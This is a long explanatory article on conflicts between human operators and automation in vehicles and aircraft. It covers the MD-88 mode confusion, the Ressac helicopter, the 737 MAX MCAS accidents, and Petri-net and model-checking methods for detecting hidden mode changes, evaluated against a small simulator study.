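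Joint planning divides the resource according to the situation. In the simplest version, a computer scales down both demands until they fit. If the driver's and the automation's demands are each 7.5 metres per second squared on the road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, each is reduced to about 5.5. The car then moves 2 metres sideways in roughly 22 metres, so it clears the obstacle 25 metres ahead while also slowing down.

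A planner can also use the same tyre grip first for braking and then for steering. In a simulation in *Collision Avoidance Path Planning and Tracking Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, a car travelling at 120 km/h encountered a stationary obstacle 70 metres ahead. It braked hard, then began to steer 20 metres from the obstacle and avoided it. One controller made both decisions, so the simulation involved no conflict with a driver.

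Jonasson, Halleröd and Johansson tested a version with a driver at Volvo Cars. After the driver starts to swerve, the system helps the car follow a planned escape path by adding force to the steering and braking some wheels more than others. The uneven braking helps turn the car, so it supports the swerve instead of competing with it. Because the driver acts first, the system doesn't have to infer whether the driver wants to steer, but it can't help a driver who never begins to swerve.

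To make a good joint plan, the planner needs accurate information about the driver and the road. Drivers who swerve tend to steer in the direction the obstacle is moving, according to research cited in *Interaction of oculomotor and manual behavior*. If the plan is to pass behind a crossing pedestrian, the driver might therefore steer the other way. The planner also has to estimate the friction coefficient. If the road is wet and the coefficient is 0.4 instead of 0.8, the tyres can provide only 3.9 metres per second squared of acceleration in total, and a plan that requires more will fail. Planning is easier on a satellite, because Sherwood and colleagues' software has each activity's requirements before it starts, whereas a driver swerves without notice. For example, an instrument can reserve 80 units of solar power for as long as it is recording.

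The third method is to keep a reserve. The automation could limit its braking to 6 metres per second squared, so that the driver always has about 5 left for steering. The car then needs 64 metres to stop from 100 km/h instead of 49. If the obstacle is 49 metres away and the driver does not steer, the car hits it at nearly 50 km/h, whereas full braking would have stopped it just in time. Since many drivers brake or do nothing, the reserve would do more harm than good in a large share of emergencies.

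An aircraft can keep a margin while giving up less. Limiting bank to 30 degrees would keep the example aircraft's climb rate above 4 metres per second at full thrust. But its tightest turn would then have a radius of about 1.8 kilometres, compared with 1.0 kilometre at 45 degrees, and might be too wide for a valley.

A car could avoid much of the braking loss from a fixed margin by braking fully until the driver turns the wheel, and only then easing off. The system would have to distinguish a deliberate swerve from a startled jerk of the wheel within a few tenths of a second. If it mistook a jerk for a swerve, it would ease off the brakes while the driver still needed full braking.

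## Conflicts from differing information

In Pizziol and colleagues' example of an information conflict, two agents want an aircraft to be at 5,000 feet, but agent A estimates its altitude at 6,000 feet and agent B at 4,000. A simple control rule shows what would happen next. Suppose each agent commands a vertical speed in proportion to the error it calculates:

command = k × (target altitude − estimated altitude)

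If k is 1 per minute, an agent that estimates the aircraft is 1,000 feet too low commands a climb of 1,000 feet per minute. Agent A therefore commands a descent of 1,000 feet per minute, and agent B commands a climb of 1,000 feet per minute. If the aircraft responds to the average of the two commands, it stays at the same altitude.

The rule does not include the true altitude. The aircraft stays at 4,000 feet if B is right and at 6,000 feet if A is right. If each is wrong by 1,000 feet, the aircraft is already at 5,000 feet and both agents are trying to move it away from that altitude.

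The standoff is also stable, so together the agents hold the aircraft at an altitude that is wrong by both their estimates. Suppose a gust lifts the aircraft by 200 feet, and both estimates rise by the same amount. A now commands a descent of 1,200 feet per minute and B a climb of 800, so the aircraft sinks back to its earlier altitude.

If A responds twice as strongly as B, the aircraft descends by 333 feet and stops when the commands balance again. If A instead keeps adding to its command for as long as its error lasts, B's opposition only delays A, and the aircraft descends until A's estimate is 5,000 feet. If B's estimate is correct, the aircraft is then at 3,000 feet. An agent that accumulates its corrections overrides one that does not, whether or not its information is correct.

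If the agents compared their estimates, they would find a difference of 2,000 feet but would not know which estimate was right. If they agreed to use the average, both would estimate 5,000 feet and stop issuing commands. This would end the conflict, but the aircraft might still be 1,000 feet too low. To find the error, they would need a third source, such as another altimeter.

### The aircraft, the mode and the procedure

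In the altitude example, the agents disagree about a fact, the aircraft's position. Either can be wrong, and only a better measurement can settle the disagreement.

An operator can also be wrong about which mode the automation is in. The autopilot's record of its mode is normally correct, so the operator is the one who needs information.

Disagreements about procedure concern which instructions apply or which step the agents have reached. Sensor data cannot settle these disagreements, because the answer depends on what the people who wrote the procedure intended.

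Mistakes about mode and procedure often become apparent through an automation surprise, in which the automation does something the operator did not expect. *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) traces such surprises to a mismatch between the system's behaviour and the operator's mental model of it. *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* (Mauro) identifies two main causes, a poor mental model and poor information about the automation's current state. A pilot may know which mode is active but misunderstand what it does, or may know what each mode does but not which one is active.

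A surprise does not always mean a conflict, because the unexpected action may be harmless.

An operator may miss a mode change because the automation gives no signal (a hidden transition) or because the operator does not notice the signal (an unseen transition). Pizziol and colleagues regard the hidden transition as a structural deficiency of the design and the unseen one as a potential vulnerability.

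### The MD-88 that did not level off

One of the best-known mode conflicts happened in a NASA simulator study, in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Researchers call it "kill the capture" because the pilot unintentionally cancelled the capture function that would have levelled the aircraft off. According to Rushby and colleagues, the crew had broken off an approach, levelled at 2,100 feet and received clearance to climb to 5,000 feet.

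| Moment | Action | Autopilot's climb mode | Capture function |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 2,100 feet | The captain sets 5,000 feet and a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute | Vertical speed | Armed |
| Passing 4,000 feet | The captain presses the airspeed button | Indicated airspeed | Armed |
| 3 seconds later | The autopilot starts to level off | Altitude capture | Disarmed |
| 0.1 seconds later | The captain turns the vertical-speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute | Vertical speed | Disarmed |

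When the autopilot enters altitude-capture mode, it disarms the capture function, which is no longer needed. But when the captain turned the wheel, the autopilot left that mode without re-arming the function, so it was no longer set to stop at 5,000 feet. The aircraft passed that altitude at about 4,000 feet per minute, and the captain remarked, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the altitude-hold button and switched off the automatic throttle, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

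His explanation was wrong. The function had armed, but he had cancelled its effect himself. If he had turned the wheel a fraction of a second earlier, the function would still have been armed and the aircraft would have levelled off as he intended.

According to *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, the pilot wanted a less abrupt level-off and had just checked the altimeter, the vertical-speed indicator and the mode display when he reached for the wheel. The mode changed while his hand was moving, and a tenth of a second is too short for anyone to read a new mode and stop.

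The display showed the change, so this was an unseen transition. After the captain touched the wheel, the aircraft took roughly 12 seconds to climb the last 800 feet, and the window for armed functions was blank the whole time. That window also goes blank in a normal level-off, so to detect the problem he had to read it together with the vertical-speed mode shown beside it.

Rushby and colleagues describe a mental model that a pilot might plausibly use. In this model, the climb mode determines how the aircraft climbs, and the capture function determines whether it stops. Once armed, the capture function stays armed until the aircraft reaches the target altitude or the pilot cancels it. The model is correct except during the few seconds of levelling off, so a pilot could rely on it for many flights without discovering the mistake.

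Pizziol and colleagues class this case as an information conflict because the contradiction between the captain and the autopilot depended on missing information. After the captain turned the wheel, the autopilot's task was to climb without limit, while he wanted to stop at 5,000 feet. This might look like a goal conflict if an autopilot's goal can be read from its mode. But the captain had given it that task without realising, and would have changed it if he had known.

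### The helicopter that skipped a waypoint

A dispute about procedure arose by chance in July 2011, while ONERA was testing the planning software of its uncrewed helicopter Ressac. According to Pizziol and colleagues, the three-phase plan was for Ressac to fly to waypoint alpha, then beta, then gamma.

1. Ressac was flying itself towards alpha when it began to rain.
2. The safety pilot took over to land it by hand.
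3. While flying by hand, he happened to pass over alpha.
4. The software registered that Ressac had reached alpha and moved on to the second phase.
5. The ground crew's procedure did not move on, because it could accept that update only during automatic flight.
6. The rain stopped, and the safety pilot gave control back to the software.
7. Ressac headed for beta, while the crew expected it to resume its flight to alpha.

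The crew began to panic. The pilots and about a dozen other team members present all mistook the helicopter's behaviour for a failure.

The software also lacked information, because it could not detect the position of the safety pilot's cut-off switch. The rules allowed a change of phase only in automatic flight, but the software could not register that automatic flight had ended and a person had taken over. The crew therefore did not know that the phase had changed.

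It is unclear whether the crew or the software was right about the phase. The helicopter had been over alpha, as the plan required, but only by accident. The software was right to continue if the first phase was meant simply to get the helicopter there, but the crew was right to expect a second attempt if it was meant to test automatic flight along that leg. The designers could have settled this beforehand by deciding whether a waypoint reached by hand should count, whereas better sensors would not have helped.

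### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

In two accidents involving Boeing 737 MAX 8s, flight software acted on false information about the aircraft and the pilots tried to counter its commands. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 on board.

The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), responded to a high angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls. MCAS lowered the nose by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS relied on only one of them, according to the Indonesian findings reported in AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*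 (2019).

The pilots could turn the stabiliser back with electric trim switches, or hold the nose up by pulling on the control column. Investigators give the stabiliser's position in units, where lower numbers mean more nose-down.

The official account of the Lion Air flight is *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. Engineers had replaced the left sensor the day before the accident. The left and right sensors' readings differed by about 21 degrees from the take-off run until the recording ended. The captain's and first officer's displays showed different speeds and altitudes, and the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall.

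When the crew retracted the wing flaps, automatic trim moved the stabiliser from 6.1 to 3.8 units in about ten seconds. The captain called for the flaps again, and the automatic trim then ran mostly in bursts of one or two seconds. MCAS activated when the flaps were fully up again, nearly three minutes after the first retraction. The cockpit recorder had picked up no discussion of retracting them.

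The automation activated 21 times over the next five minutes, according to KNKT. The crew countered each activation with nose-up trim, usually bringing the stabiliser back to between about 5 and 6 units. The captain then asked the first officer to take control. In the following minute, the automation trimmed the nose down for about 23 seconds in total, while the first officer trimmed it up for about 10, and the stabiliser went from 5.4 to 0.3 units. The first officer was pulling on the control column with a force of 93 pounds (about 42 kilograms), but the aircraft dived into the sea.

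This resembles the altitude example in which one agent accumulates its corrections. The stabiliser stays where it is left, so any nose-down trim that the pilots did not reverse was still there when MCAS next activated. The captain prevented a build-up by reversing nearly all of the trim each time, but the first officer's shorter corrections let it accumulate.

EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the official Ethiopian report, describes a more extreme sensor fault. Shortly after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one reached no more than 15.3. The false reading raised the calculated minimum speed above the aircraft's actual speed, so the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate. The autopilot disconnected after about half a minute.

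Four seconds later, with the flaps up, MCAS activated for 9 seconds and moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units. The captain trimmed up for only 2 seconds. About 5 seconds after he stopped, MCAS activated again, and he trimmed up for 9 seconds. The first officer then suggested the cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim, and the captain agreed. They probably used them 38 seconds after the first activation. MCAS issued a third command, but the stabiliser did not move.

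The aircraft was still badly out of trim, with the stabiliser at 2.3 units. The nose rose when both pilots pulled back but dropped when only one did. The first officer tried to trim by hand and said it was not working. Meanwhile, the aircraft exceeded its maximum speed of 340 knots. After about two and a half minutes, the crew switched the electric trim back on and made two brief nose-up inputs. MCAS activated a fourth time, moving the stabiliser to 1 unit, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

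### Why these were information conflicts

MCAS and the 737 MAX pilots could give opposing trim commands without having different goals. If the angle of attack had been as high as the left sensor indicated, lowering the nose would have been a sensible way to prevent a stall. With the right sensor's reading, there would have been no reason to lower it, so correct information would have ended the conflict without changing anyone's goal. At Nagoya in 1994, by contrast, the goals were contradictory, because the autopilot was flying a go-around while the crew tried to land.

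These cases are conflicts from differing information, despite the sensor fault, because MCAS carried out its rules as designed on a false reading. A fault that jammed the stabiliser would be a simple machine failure, because no information could correct it.

The pilots too had conflicting evidence, because the left sensor also affected the captain's displays and stall warning. On the Ethiopian flight, the captain's column shook to warn of a stall while another system displayed "PULL UP" because the aircraft was sinking towards the ground. Nobody in the cockpit could see the true angle of attack and compare it with the value MCAS was using.

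The Lion Air crew's information about the world differed from the automation's, and the crew also did not know the rules the automation followed. *B38M, en-route, northeast of Jakarta Indonesia, 2018*, a summary of the investigation, describes MCAS as "undisclosed". The summary also reports that the previous crew had similar problems but made an incomplete entry in the defect record.

Differing information does not fully explain the accidents. According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, EAIB named MCAS's repeated nose-down commands, triggered by the false sensor reading, as the probable cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board objected that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance, and published its comments itself in December 2022 because the Ethiopian report had left them out (NTSB, 2022).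 The dispute affects how much weight to give the crew's actions, but it does not change why the software and the pilots moved the stabiliser in opposite directions.

### What the redesign changed

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide for 20 months while Boeing changed it, according to Flightradar24. In a 2019 statement, Boeing said the most significant change was a redesign of how the sensors work with MCAS.

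The software version that the US Federal Aviation Administration certified in November 2020 compares the readings from both sensors and does not activate MCAS if they differ too much. MCAS activates only once for each high reading, and it cannot move the stabiliser so far that the pilots cannot control the nose with the control column alone.

The comparison would have kept MCAS off in both accidents, where the sensors differed by about 21 degrees in one and by up to 59 degrees in the other. Two readings alone cannot show which sensor is faulty, so the software stops acting when they disagree, and the function is lost when a sensor fails. The comparison would not help if both sensors gave the same false reading, but the other two changes would limit the damage by preventing MCAS from accumulating one correction after another.

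A single sensor's data can sometimes reveal an error. EAIB found that the Ethiopian aircraft's left-hand computer had calculated a minimum speed above the maximum permitted speed, and that this produced no alert. An aircraft cannot satisfy both limits, so a check for impossible values could have detected the error without using data from the other sensor.

### Sharing the decision

Pizziol and colleagues (2012) propose two remedies for information conflicts: sharing the decision and informing the other agent. They apply both to a device whose state one agent can change without the other's knowledge. To share the decision, the designer removes the right to change the state alone.

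A shared decision would have suited Ressac. Before resuming automatic flight, the software could have proposed flying to beta and waited for the crew to accept or to choose alpha. The helicopter was returning from manual control anyway, so a few seconds' delay would probably have done little harm.

Requiring confirmation suits the MD-88 less well. If the autopilot had to ask before levelling off, the pilot would have an extra task during a busy part of the flight, and a pilot who missed the request would fly through the target altitude. It would be better to require confirmation of the captain's last action, because that action removed the altitude limit. But he would still have had to understand the question and answer it within about 12 seconds.

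Some automatic changes can't wait for the pilot's agreement. Pizziol and colleagues note that existing autopilots disconnect when the aircraft exceeds its speed limits, because no control law can fly it outside them. Refusing consent would not enable the autopilot to keep flying. Stall protection would also be of little use if it had to wait for a distracted pilot's approval.

### Informing the other agent

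Informing the other agent leaves the machine able to act at once. If that agent is a computer, the designer can check that the message arrives and specify its effect. One remedy for Ressac was to give its software the position of the safety pilot's switch, and one for MCAS was to give it the second sensor's reading. Both pieces of information already existed elsewhere on board.

Pizziol and colleagues acknowledge that a human may miss or misunderstand a message. The MD-88 captain missed a correct display, and in the researchers' later experiment, so did most of the ten pilots when their autopilot began an unexpected climb.

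On the Ethiopian flight, the crew noticed an anti-ice warning but did not connect it with the problem. The warning lit up about four seconds after the sensor readings began to diverge. The first officer called it out and the captain acknowledged it. The anti-ice system heats the vane that measures the angle of attack, but the warning's label did not indicate that the stall warning and speed displays were affected. About four minutes later, when the crew reviewed the warnings, the captain said "Left Alpha Vane", the name of the faulty sensor. MCAS activated for the last time within about half a minute.

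Too many messages can be as unhelpful as too few. Within a minute of take-off, the Lion Air first officer had called out disagreeing speeds, a brake warning and disagreeing altitudes. He asked the controller for the aircraft's altitude, and the controller said 900 feet, while the captain's display showed 790 and his own showed 1,040. The captain later called for the checklist on unreliable airspeed, which took the first officer more than a minute to find. He was still working through it more than two minutes later, while MCAS kept activating. The alerts were about symptoms, and led him to a checklist for one of them.

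Designers also have to allow time for a person to understand a message. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing had followed official guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer, and KNKT concluded that the assumptions about their response were wrong once MCAS activated repeatedly.

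Information can also be lost when one person hands control to another. The Lion Air captain had been countering MCAS for more than five minutes before he handed control to the first officer. KNKT's account of the handover includes the captain's request and the first officer's reply, "I have control", but no explanation of the trimming. If the captain had worked out how much nose-up trim each activation required, the first officer needed to know it immediately.

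Even a well-informed pilot may be unable to undo what has already happened. After the Lion Air accident, a Boeing bulletin and an FAA emergency directive pointed crews to the cutout switches. The Ethiopian Airlines crew used the switches within a minute of MCAS first activating, which stopped it from moving the stabiliser. But the aircraft was already out of trim, and the switches also disconnected the electric trim that the pilots could have used to correct it.

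Pizziol and colleagues suggest informing the operator again, or in a different way, if the first message fails. This requires some sign that the message has failed, such as an action that makes sense only if the pilot believes the old mode is still active. They also propose that the display show why the automation acted. For the unexpected level-off in their simulator, the message would be "Level-off because speed is excessive and vertical speed is inconsistent". A pilot who read it would at least know that the autopilot had not failed. But the message is long for a busy cockpit, and the software can explain only events its designers anticipated. On the 737 MAX, an explanation based on the left sensor alone would have wrongly reported that the angle of attack was too high.

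## Finding information conflicts in an autopilot's design

An operator who misses a mode change may not find out until the machine does something unexpected. Designers who find changes that an operator could miss before the aircraft flies can still alter the logic, the display or the training. Pizziol and colleagues look for these changes by modelling the autopilot and the pilot's knowledge of it as one Petri net, a diagram in which moving tokens show what can happen next.

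### Places, tokens and transitions

A Petri net has places, usually drawn as circles, and transitions, usually drawn as bars. A place represents a condition, such as "the autopilot is on", and holds a token while the condition is true. A transition represents a change, such as "the autopilot disconnects". Arrows run from places to transitions and from transitions to places.

A transition can fire when every place with an arrow into it holds enough tokens and the event attached to the transition occurs. Firing takes tokens from the places before the transition and puts tokens in the places after it. For each place:

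new tokens = old tokens − tokens taken + tokens added

In the nets described here, a transition takes or adds at most one token per place.

A device with two states, such as an autopilot that is either on or off, needs a net with four places. One pair of "on" and "off" places represents the autopilot's actual state, and the other represents what the pilot knows. At the start, both "on" places hold a token. When the pilot disconnects the autopilot, a shared transition moves both tokens to "off", because pilots know about their own actions. When the pilot reconnects it, a second shared transition moves both tokens back.

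Now add a hidden transition, in which the autopilot disconnects itself without telling the pilot. It moves only the autopilot's token.

| Last event | Autopilot's token | Pilot's token | Shared transition that can fire next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | On | On | Disconnection |
| The pilot disconnects the autopilot | Off | Off | Reconnection |
| The autopilot disconnects itself | Off | On | Neither |

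After the hidden transition, shared disconnection is dead because it needs a token in both "on" places and one of them is empty. Reconnection is also dead because it needs both tokens at "off". The button in the cockpit still works, however. On the Toulouse simulator, it both engages and disengages the autopilot, so a pilot who pressed it to switch the autopilot off would switch it on.

Pizziol and colleagues call this a deadlock, although the word usually means something stricter. *Modeling of Resource Allocation Mechanisms in Distributed Computing Systems using Petri Nets* (2021) defines a deadlock as a net in which no transition is active. *Simplification of Robotic System Model Analysis by Petri Net Meta-Model Property Transfer* (2024) uses the term "local deadlock" when one part of a net is stuck while another keeps running. This term suits a cockpit better, because an autopilot can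 keep flying the aircraft while the part of the net it shares with the pilot is stuck.

The tokens end up in the same places if the autopilot does signal the change but the pilot misses the signal (an unseen transition). The net cannot show which signals a pilot will miss, so the analyst has to decide that beforehand.

Pizziol and colleagues reject searching directly for states in which the two tokens disagree. Because nothing in the net links the autopilot's "on" to the pilot's "on", the analyst would have to list every possible disagreement, which they consider hardly feasible. It is feasible for a small autopilot, since a variable with three states, such as climb, level and descend, has only six mismatched pairs. Listing them is harder when the human side is a written procedure whose steps don't correspond one for one to the software's.

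The net for the Ressac helicopter is of this second kind, with the crew's procedure on one side and the software's plan on the other. The crew's side gets stuck because it can no longer receive the message that would move it to the second phase. The MD-88 net contains only autopilot modes and has no places for the pilot's knowledge. The autopilot needs a token in either "capture armed" or "capture mode" to hold the target altitude. The captain's last action left both empty, so the transition to altitude hold was dead when the aircraft reached 5,000 feet.

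A dead transition does not prove a conflict, because a pilot who wanted to climb past 5,000 feet would leave the MD-88 net in the same state. The result also depends on which modes and changes the analyst includes, and Pizziol and colleagues included only those they considered relevant. If they had let the pilot arm the capture function again, the transition to altitude hold would not have been dead until the aircraft passed 5,000 feet.

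### Three patterns of hidden change

Pizziol and colleagues turn the three designs that accident analysts have criticised into patterns that an analyst can look for in a larger net.

| Pattern | What happens | What the pilot gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Automated behaviour | The autopilot changes state by itself | Believes the old state is still active |
| Limits on the operator's authority | The pilot changes the state, and the autopilot changes it back | Believes the new state is still active |
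| Side effect | The pilot changes one setting, and a second setting changes with it | Is right about the first setting and wrong about the second |

When a pilot changes how the autopilot steers left and right, the autopilot might, as a side effect, also change how it climbs. The pilot's token for steering moves correctly, but the one for climbing stays where it was. Any later transition that needs the pilot and the autopilot to agree about the climb is then dead.

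The first two patterns can describe the same event. Suppose a pilot stops a climb by pushing the vertical-speed knob, and the autopilot starts climbing again because the aircraft is near its maximum speed. Pizziol and colleagues class this as automated behaviour because their analysis begins with the aircraft already levelling off. If the analysis began one step earlier, the event would fit the pattern for limits on authority, since the pilot changed "climb" to "level" and the autopilot changed it back.

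### Rushby's method

John Rushby, at the research institute SRI International, developed an earlier method that starts from what the pilot might believe. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) describes the autopilot and a plausible mental model of it as two sets of states and rules. A program then tries every possible sequence of events on both and stops when they disagree. This exhaustive search is called model checking.

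Rushby's model of the MD-88 autopilot has two variables, the climb mode and whether the capture function is armed. Its rules cover the pilot's button presses, the approach to the target altitude and the arrival there. The mental model has one variable, whether the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the target. The two agree if this statement is always true:

pilot expects a stop = capture function armed, or capture mode active

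The program took 0.24 seconds to find a sequence that breaks the rule. The same sequence had surprised the MD-88 captain.

Rushby also used the program to test repairs. Leveson and Palmer, who had examined the same logic by hand, suggested keeping the capture function armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby made this change, the program found a new mismatch, in which choosing altitude hold during the climb disarmed the function while the pilot still expected it to be armed. He corrected that, and the program found another. A pilot who pressed the capture button during the level-off would disarm the function, but the aircraft would continue to level off. After one more change, the autopilot and the mental model matched in all seven states that the program could reach.

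Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that reverses the pilot's belief at random. The program found many mismatches. He then added a light that shows whether the capture function is armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. With the light, none of the pilot's actions led to a surprise. This result assumes that the pilot always checks the light, and the MD-88 captain's experience with the mode display makes that assumption doubtful.

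Pizziol and colleagues object that Rushby's method requires assumptions about what the crew believes. Rushby argues that the mental model need not match any particular pilot's, because a design is prone to error if the training material encourages a belief that leads to a surprise. However, even experts disagree about what pilots need to know. *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design* (Crow, Javaux and Rushby, 2000) reports a survey of seven Airbus instructors and test pilots on the conditions behind 268 possible mode changes on the A340. The experts rated how important it was for safety that a pilot knew each condition. They agreed on some mode changes but differed widely on others.

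The Toulouse method also assumes that the pilot knows the autopilot's rules and can be wrong only about its current state. Its Petri net can therefore find surprises that arise when the pilot misses a signal, whereas Rushby's method can find those that arise when a pilot sees every signal but has learned a rule wrongly. Rushby partly accounts for missed signals by modelling a forgetful pilot, though he acknowledges that his approach does not cover excessive demands on an operator's attention.

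Later researchers extended the comparison between a system and a mental model. *State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions* (Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur) defines a formal match between the two, called "full-control", and describes applying it to a realistic autopilot model. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the exhaustive search with simulation to find problems between pilots and automation early in design.

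A designer can sometimes find information conflicts without a model of the pilot. Crow and colleagues analysed a surprise that had occurred several times in airline service on the Airbus A320. A crew descending steeply on approach would select vertical-speed mode and, as Airbus recommended, set the target altitude to the one they would need if they abandoned the landing. If they then extended the flaps too early, the maximum permitted speed dropped below the aircraft's actual speed. To protect the aircraft, the autopilot switched to a mode that gives priority to airspeed. Because the target altitude was above the aircraft, it entered the climbing version of that mode, and the aircraft climbed while the crew expected it to descend.

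Crow and colleagues modelled this logic with six variables and about ten rules. They added one expectation, that a descending aircraft never switches to the climb mode, and the program found the sequence that violates it. The program found no problem with a second design, in which the autopilot stays in vertical-speed mode and reduces the commanded rate, much like a change Airbus had already made.

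This is simpler than either of the other methods, but Crow and colleagues knew which expectation to write down because they already knew about the incidents. A search for dead transitions does not require anyone to foresee the particular surprise.

### Three flagged changes in one autopilot

Pizziol and colleagues tried their method on the autopilot they had designed for their simulator. Its net tracks the aircraft's speed, its vertical speed and whether the autopilot is connected, with separate places for the autopilot's state and the pilot's knowledge. The analysis flagged three automatic changes:

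- In level flight near the maximum speed, the autopilot starts a climb.
- Above the maximum speed, the autopilot disconnects.
- In a descent near the maximum speed, the autopilot levels off.

The cockpit displays showed all three of the transitions that Pizziol and colleagues call "hidden". In the first case, for example, the actual vertical speed appeared in red. The researchers assumed that the pilot would miss the change because the feedback was poor. These are therefore potential unseen transitions, and the finding that they block the net depends partly on that assumption.

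The three changes also match the same pattern, automated behaviour, so the experiment that followed did not separately test the patterns for side effects and limits on authority.

### Ten pilots in a simulator

Ten volunteers from the ISAE campus, all general aviation (light aircraft) pilots, used the autopilot in a moving simulator of a twin-engine aircraft. They had between 55 and 12,000 flight hours. The average was about 3,000, including about 300 with automated flight decks.

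The researchers told the pilots that they would face abnormal situations. A 20-minute tutorial explained the autopilot's logic and illustrated each abnormal behaviour with a real incident. The pilots had to recall the logic correctly at least twice before starting an hour of simulator training. During that hour, the researchers provoked the same three automatic changes, and the pilots had to explain and recover from each one. The 15-minute test flight followed immediately.

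The researchers recorded a conflict when the flight data showed the automatic change. They counted it as detected if the pilot made a remark such as "What is going on here?" or took an action they judged relevant. To solve it, the pilot had to keep the aircraft within a set distance of the intended altitude or path.

| Automatic change | Limit for solving the conflict | Pilots who met it | Detected it | Solved it |
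|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb instead of level flight | 100 feet above the level-off altitude | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Disconnection during a climb | 500 feet above or below the target altitude | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Level flight instead of descent | 500 feet above or below the descent path | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The first situation came just after take-off. At 1,200 feet, the controller ordered an immediate level-off to avoid another aircraft. The pilots had already been told to accelerate to 176 knots, close to the 180-knot limit for their flap setting, so the autopilot soon began to climb. One pilot anticipated this and changed the aircraft's configuration in time to avoid the conflict. Only one of the other nine kept within the limit, and that pilot first acted after 9 seconds.

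The table of results lists seven pilots as having missed the first conflict, based on their behaviour during the flight, while the abstract gives eight, based on the pilots' own reports. The counts differ because the experimenters marked pilot 6 as having detected the conflict, probably because of a remark made in flight, since the table gives no time for a corrective action by this pilot. All eight pilots who climbed too far, including pilot 6, reported afterwards that they had noticed neither the mode change nor the excess altitude.

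The pilots explained that they had been busy entering the controller's instructions into the autopilot. This had distracted them from what the autopilot was doing.

In the second situation, the aircraft was climbing to 11,000 feet when a strong wind at 10,700 feet briefly pushed it over its maximum speed. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft kept climbing. All ten pilots noticed the problem, contrary to the model's assumption that they would miss the disconnection. They said they had been watching the altimeter because they were close to the target altitude, and saw the reading continue to rise, which could alert them to the problem even if the mode display did not.

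To correct it, the pilots only had to press the autopilot button. At 1,500 feet per minute, the aircraft would have climbed from 10,700 feet to the 11,500-foot limit in 32 seconds. Of the three pilots who failed, one did not act until 37 seconds had passed, which was too late. The other two acted after 6 and 9 seconds and still failed, while three who took 20 seconds or more succeeded. Noticing the conflict quickly was evidently not enough, and the published table does not show what the two quick pilots did wrong.

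The third situation began in a descent to 5,000 feet. At 9,000 feet, the controller told the pilots to accelerate to 325 knots, which brought the aircraft close to its maximum speed, and the autopilot levelled off. One pilot never flew fast enough to encounter the conflict. According to the abstract, every pilot detected it, but the table shows that only eight of the nine who encountered it did. Five of those eight found no relevant action. The other three acted after 25, 27 and 40 seconds, and only the quickest solved the conflict.

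These pilots had explained the same behaviour to the researchers less than a day earlier, yet most now mistook it for a failure. This casts doubt on the model's assumption that pilots know the autopilot's logic. They had been taught the rules in training but could not apply them when two, one for high speed and one for inconsistent settings, operated together.

Pizziol and colleagues report a significant difference in how often pilots solved the three conflicts (Cochran's Q(2) = 6.4, p < 0.05). Cochran's test compares yes-or-no results from the same people under several conditions. Results from the eight pilots who faced all three conflicts reproduce the published Q. One of these pilots solved the first conflict, five the second and one the third. An exact count of the possible arrangements gives p = 0.049, so the result is only just significant. If one of the five had failed to solve the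 second conflict, Q would have been 4.5 or less and the difference would not have been significant.

Even a much stronger statistical result would not explain the difference, because all the pilots faced the conflicts in the same order, and each conflict had a different workload and margin. The first occurred in a busy climb with a margin of 100 feet, and the second in a quiet phase with a margin of 500 feet. Pizziol and colleagues acknowledge that they should have varied the order and tested each conflict under different workloads.

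The choice of participants could have biased the results either way. Light-aircraft pilots have less experience of automation than airline pilots, so they may have done worse than an airline crew would. But they had also practised these situations just beforehand, which a crew on an ordinary flight would not have done.

### False alarms and missed conflicts

Pizziol and colleagues claim that their method gives no false positives, because it detects only situations that "may remain unsolved". That wording makes the claim almost impossible to disprove. One failure among ten pilots would make the prediction correct, and even if all ten succeeded, another pilot might still fail. If a quarter of all pilots would fail in a given situation, all the pilots in a group of ten would still succeed about 6 per cent of the time.

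Aviation rules require a catastrophic event to have a probability of less than one in a billion per flight hour, so a conflict that most pilots solve can still be unacceptable. This is a good reason to use a low threshold for counting a conflict as real. But by that threshold, a method that flags everything a pilot might conceivably get wrong would also have no false positives, and it would be little help to a designer who has to choose what to fix.

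The Toulouse experiment included only automatic changes that the method had flagged. It supports the conclusion that the method found at least three changes in this autopilot that some trained pilots could not handle. It does not show whether the method can separate dangerous changes from harmless ones. To show that, the experiment would also have needed to include unflagged changes, and pilots would have had to handle those well and the flagged ones badly.

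Pizziol and colleagues do not guarantee that the method finds every conflict. It cannot find one that arises from a mode or change the analyst left out of the net. It also misses conflicts in which the pilot sees a signal but misunderstands it.

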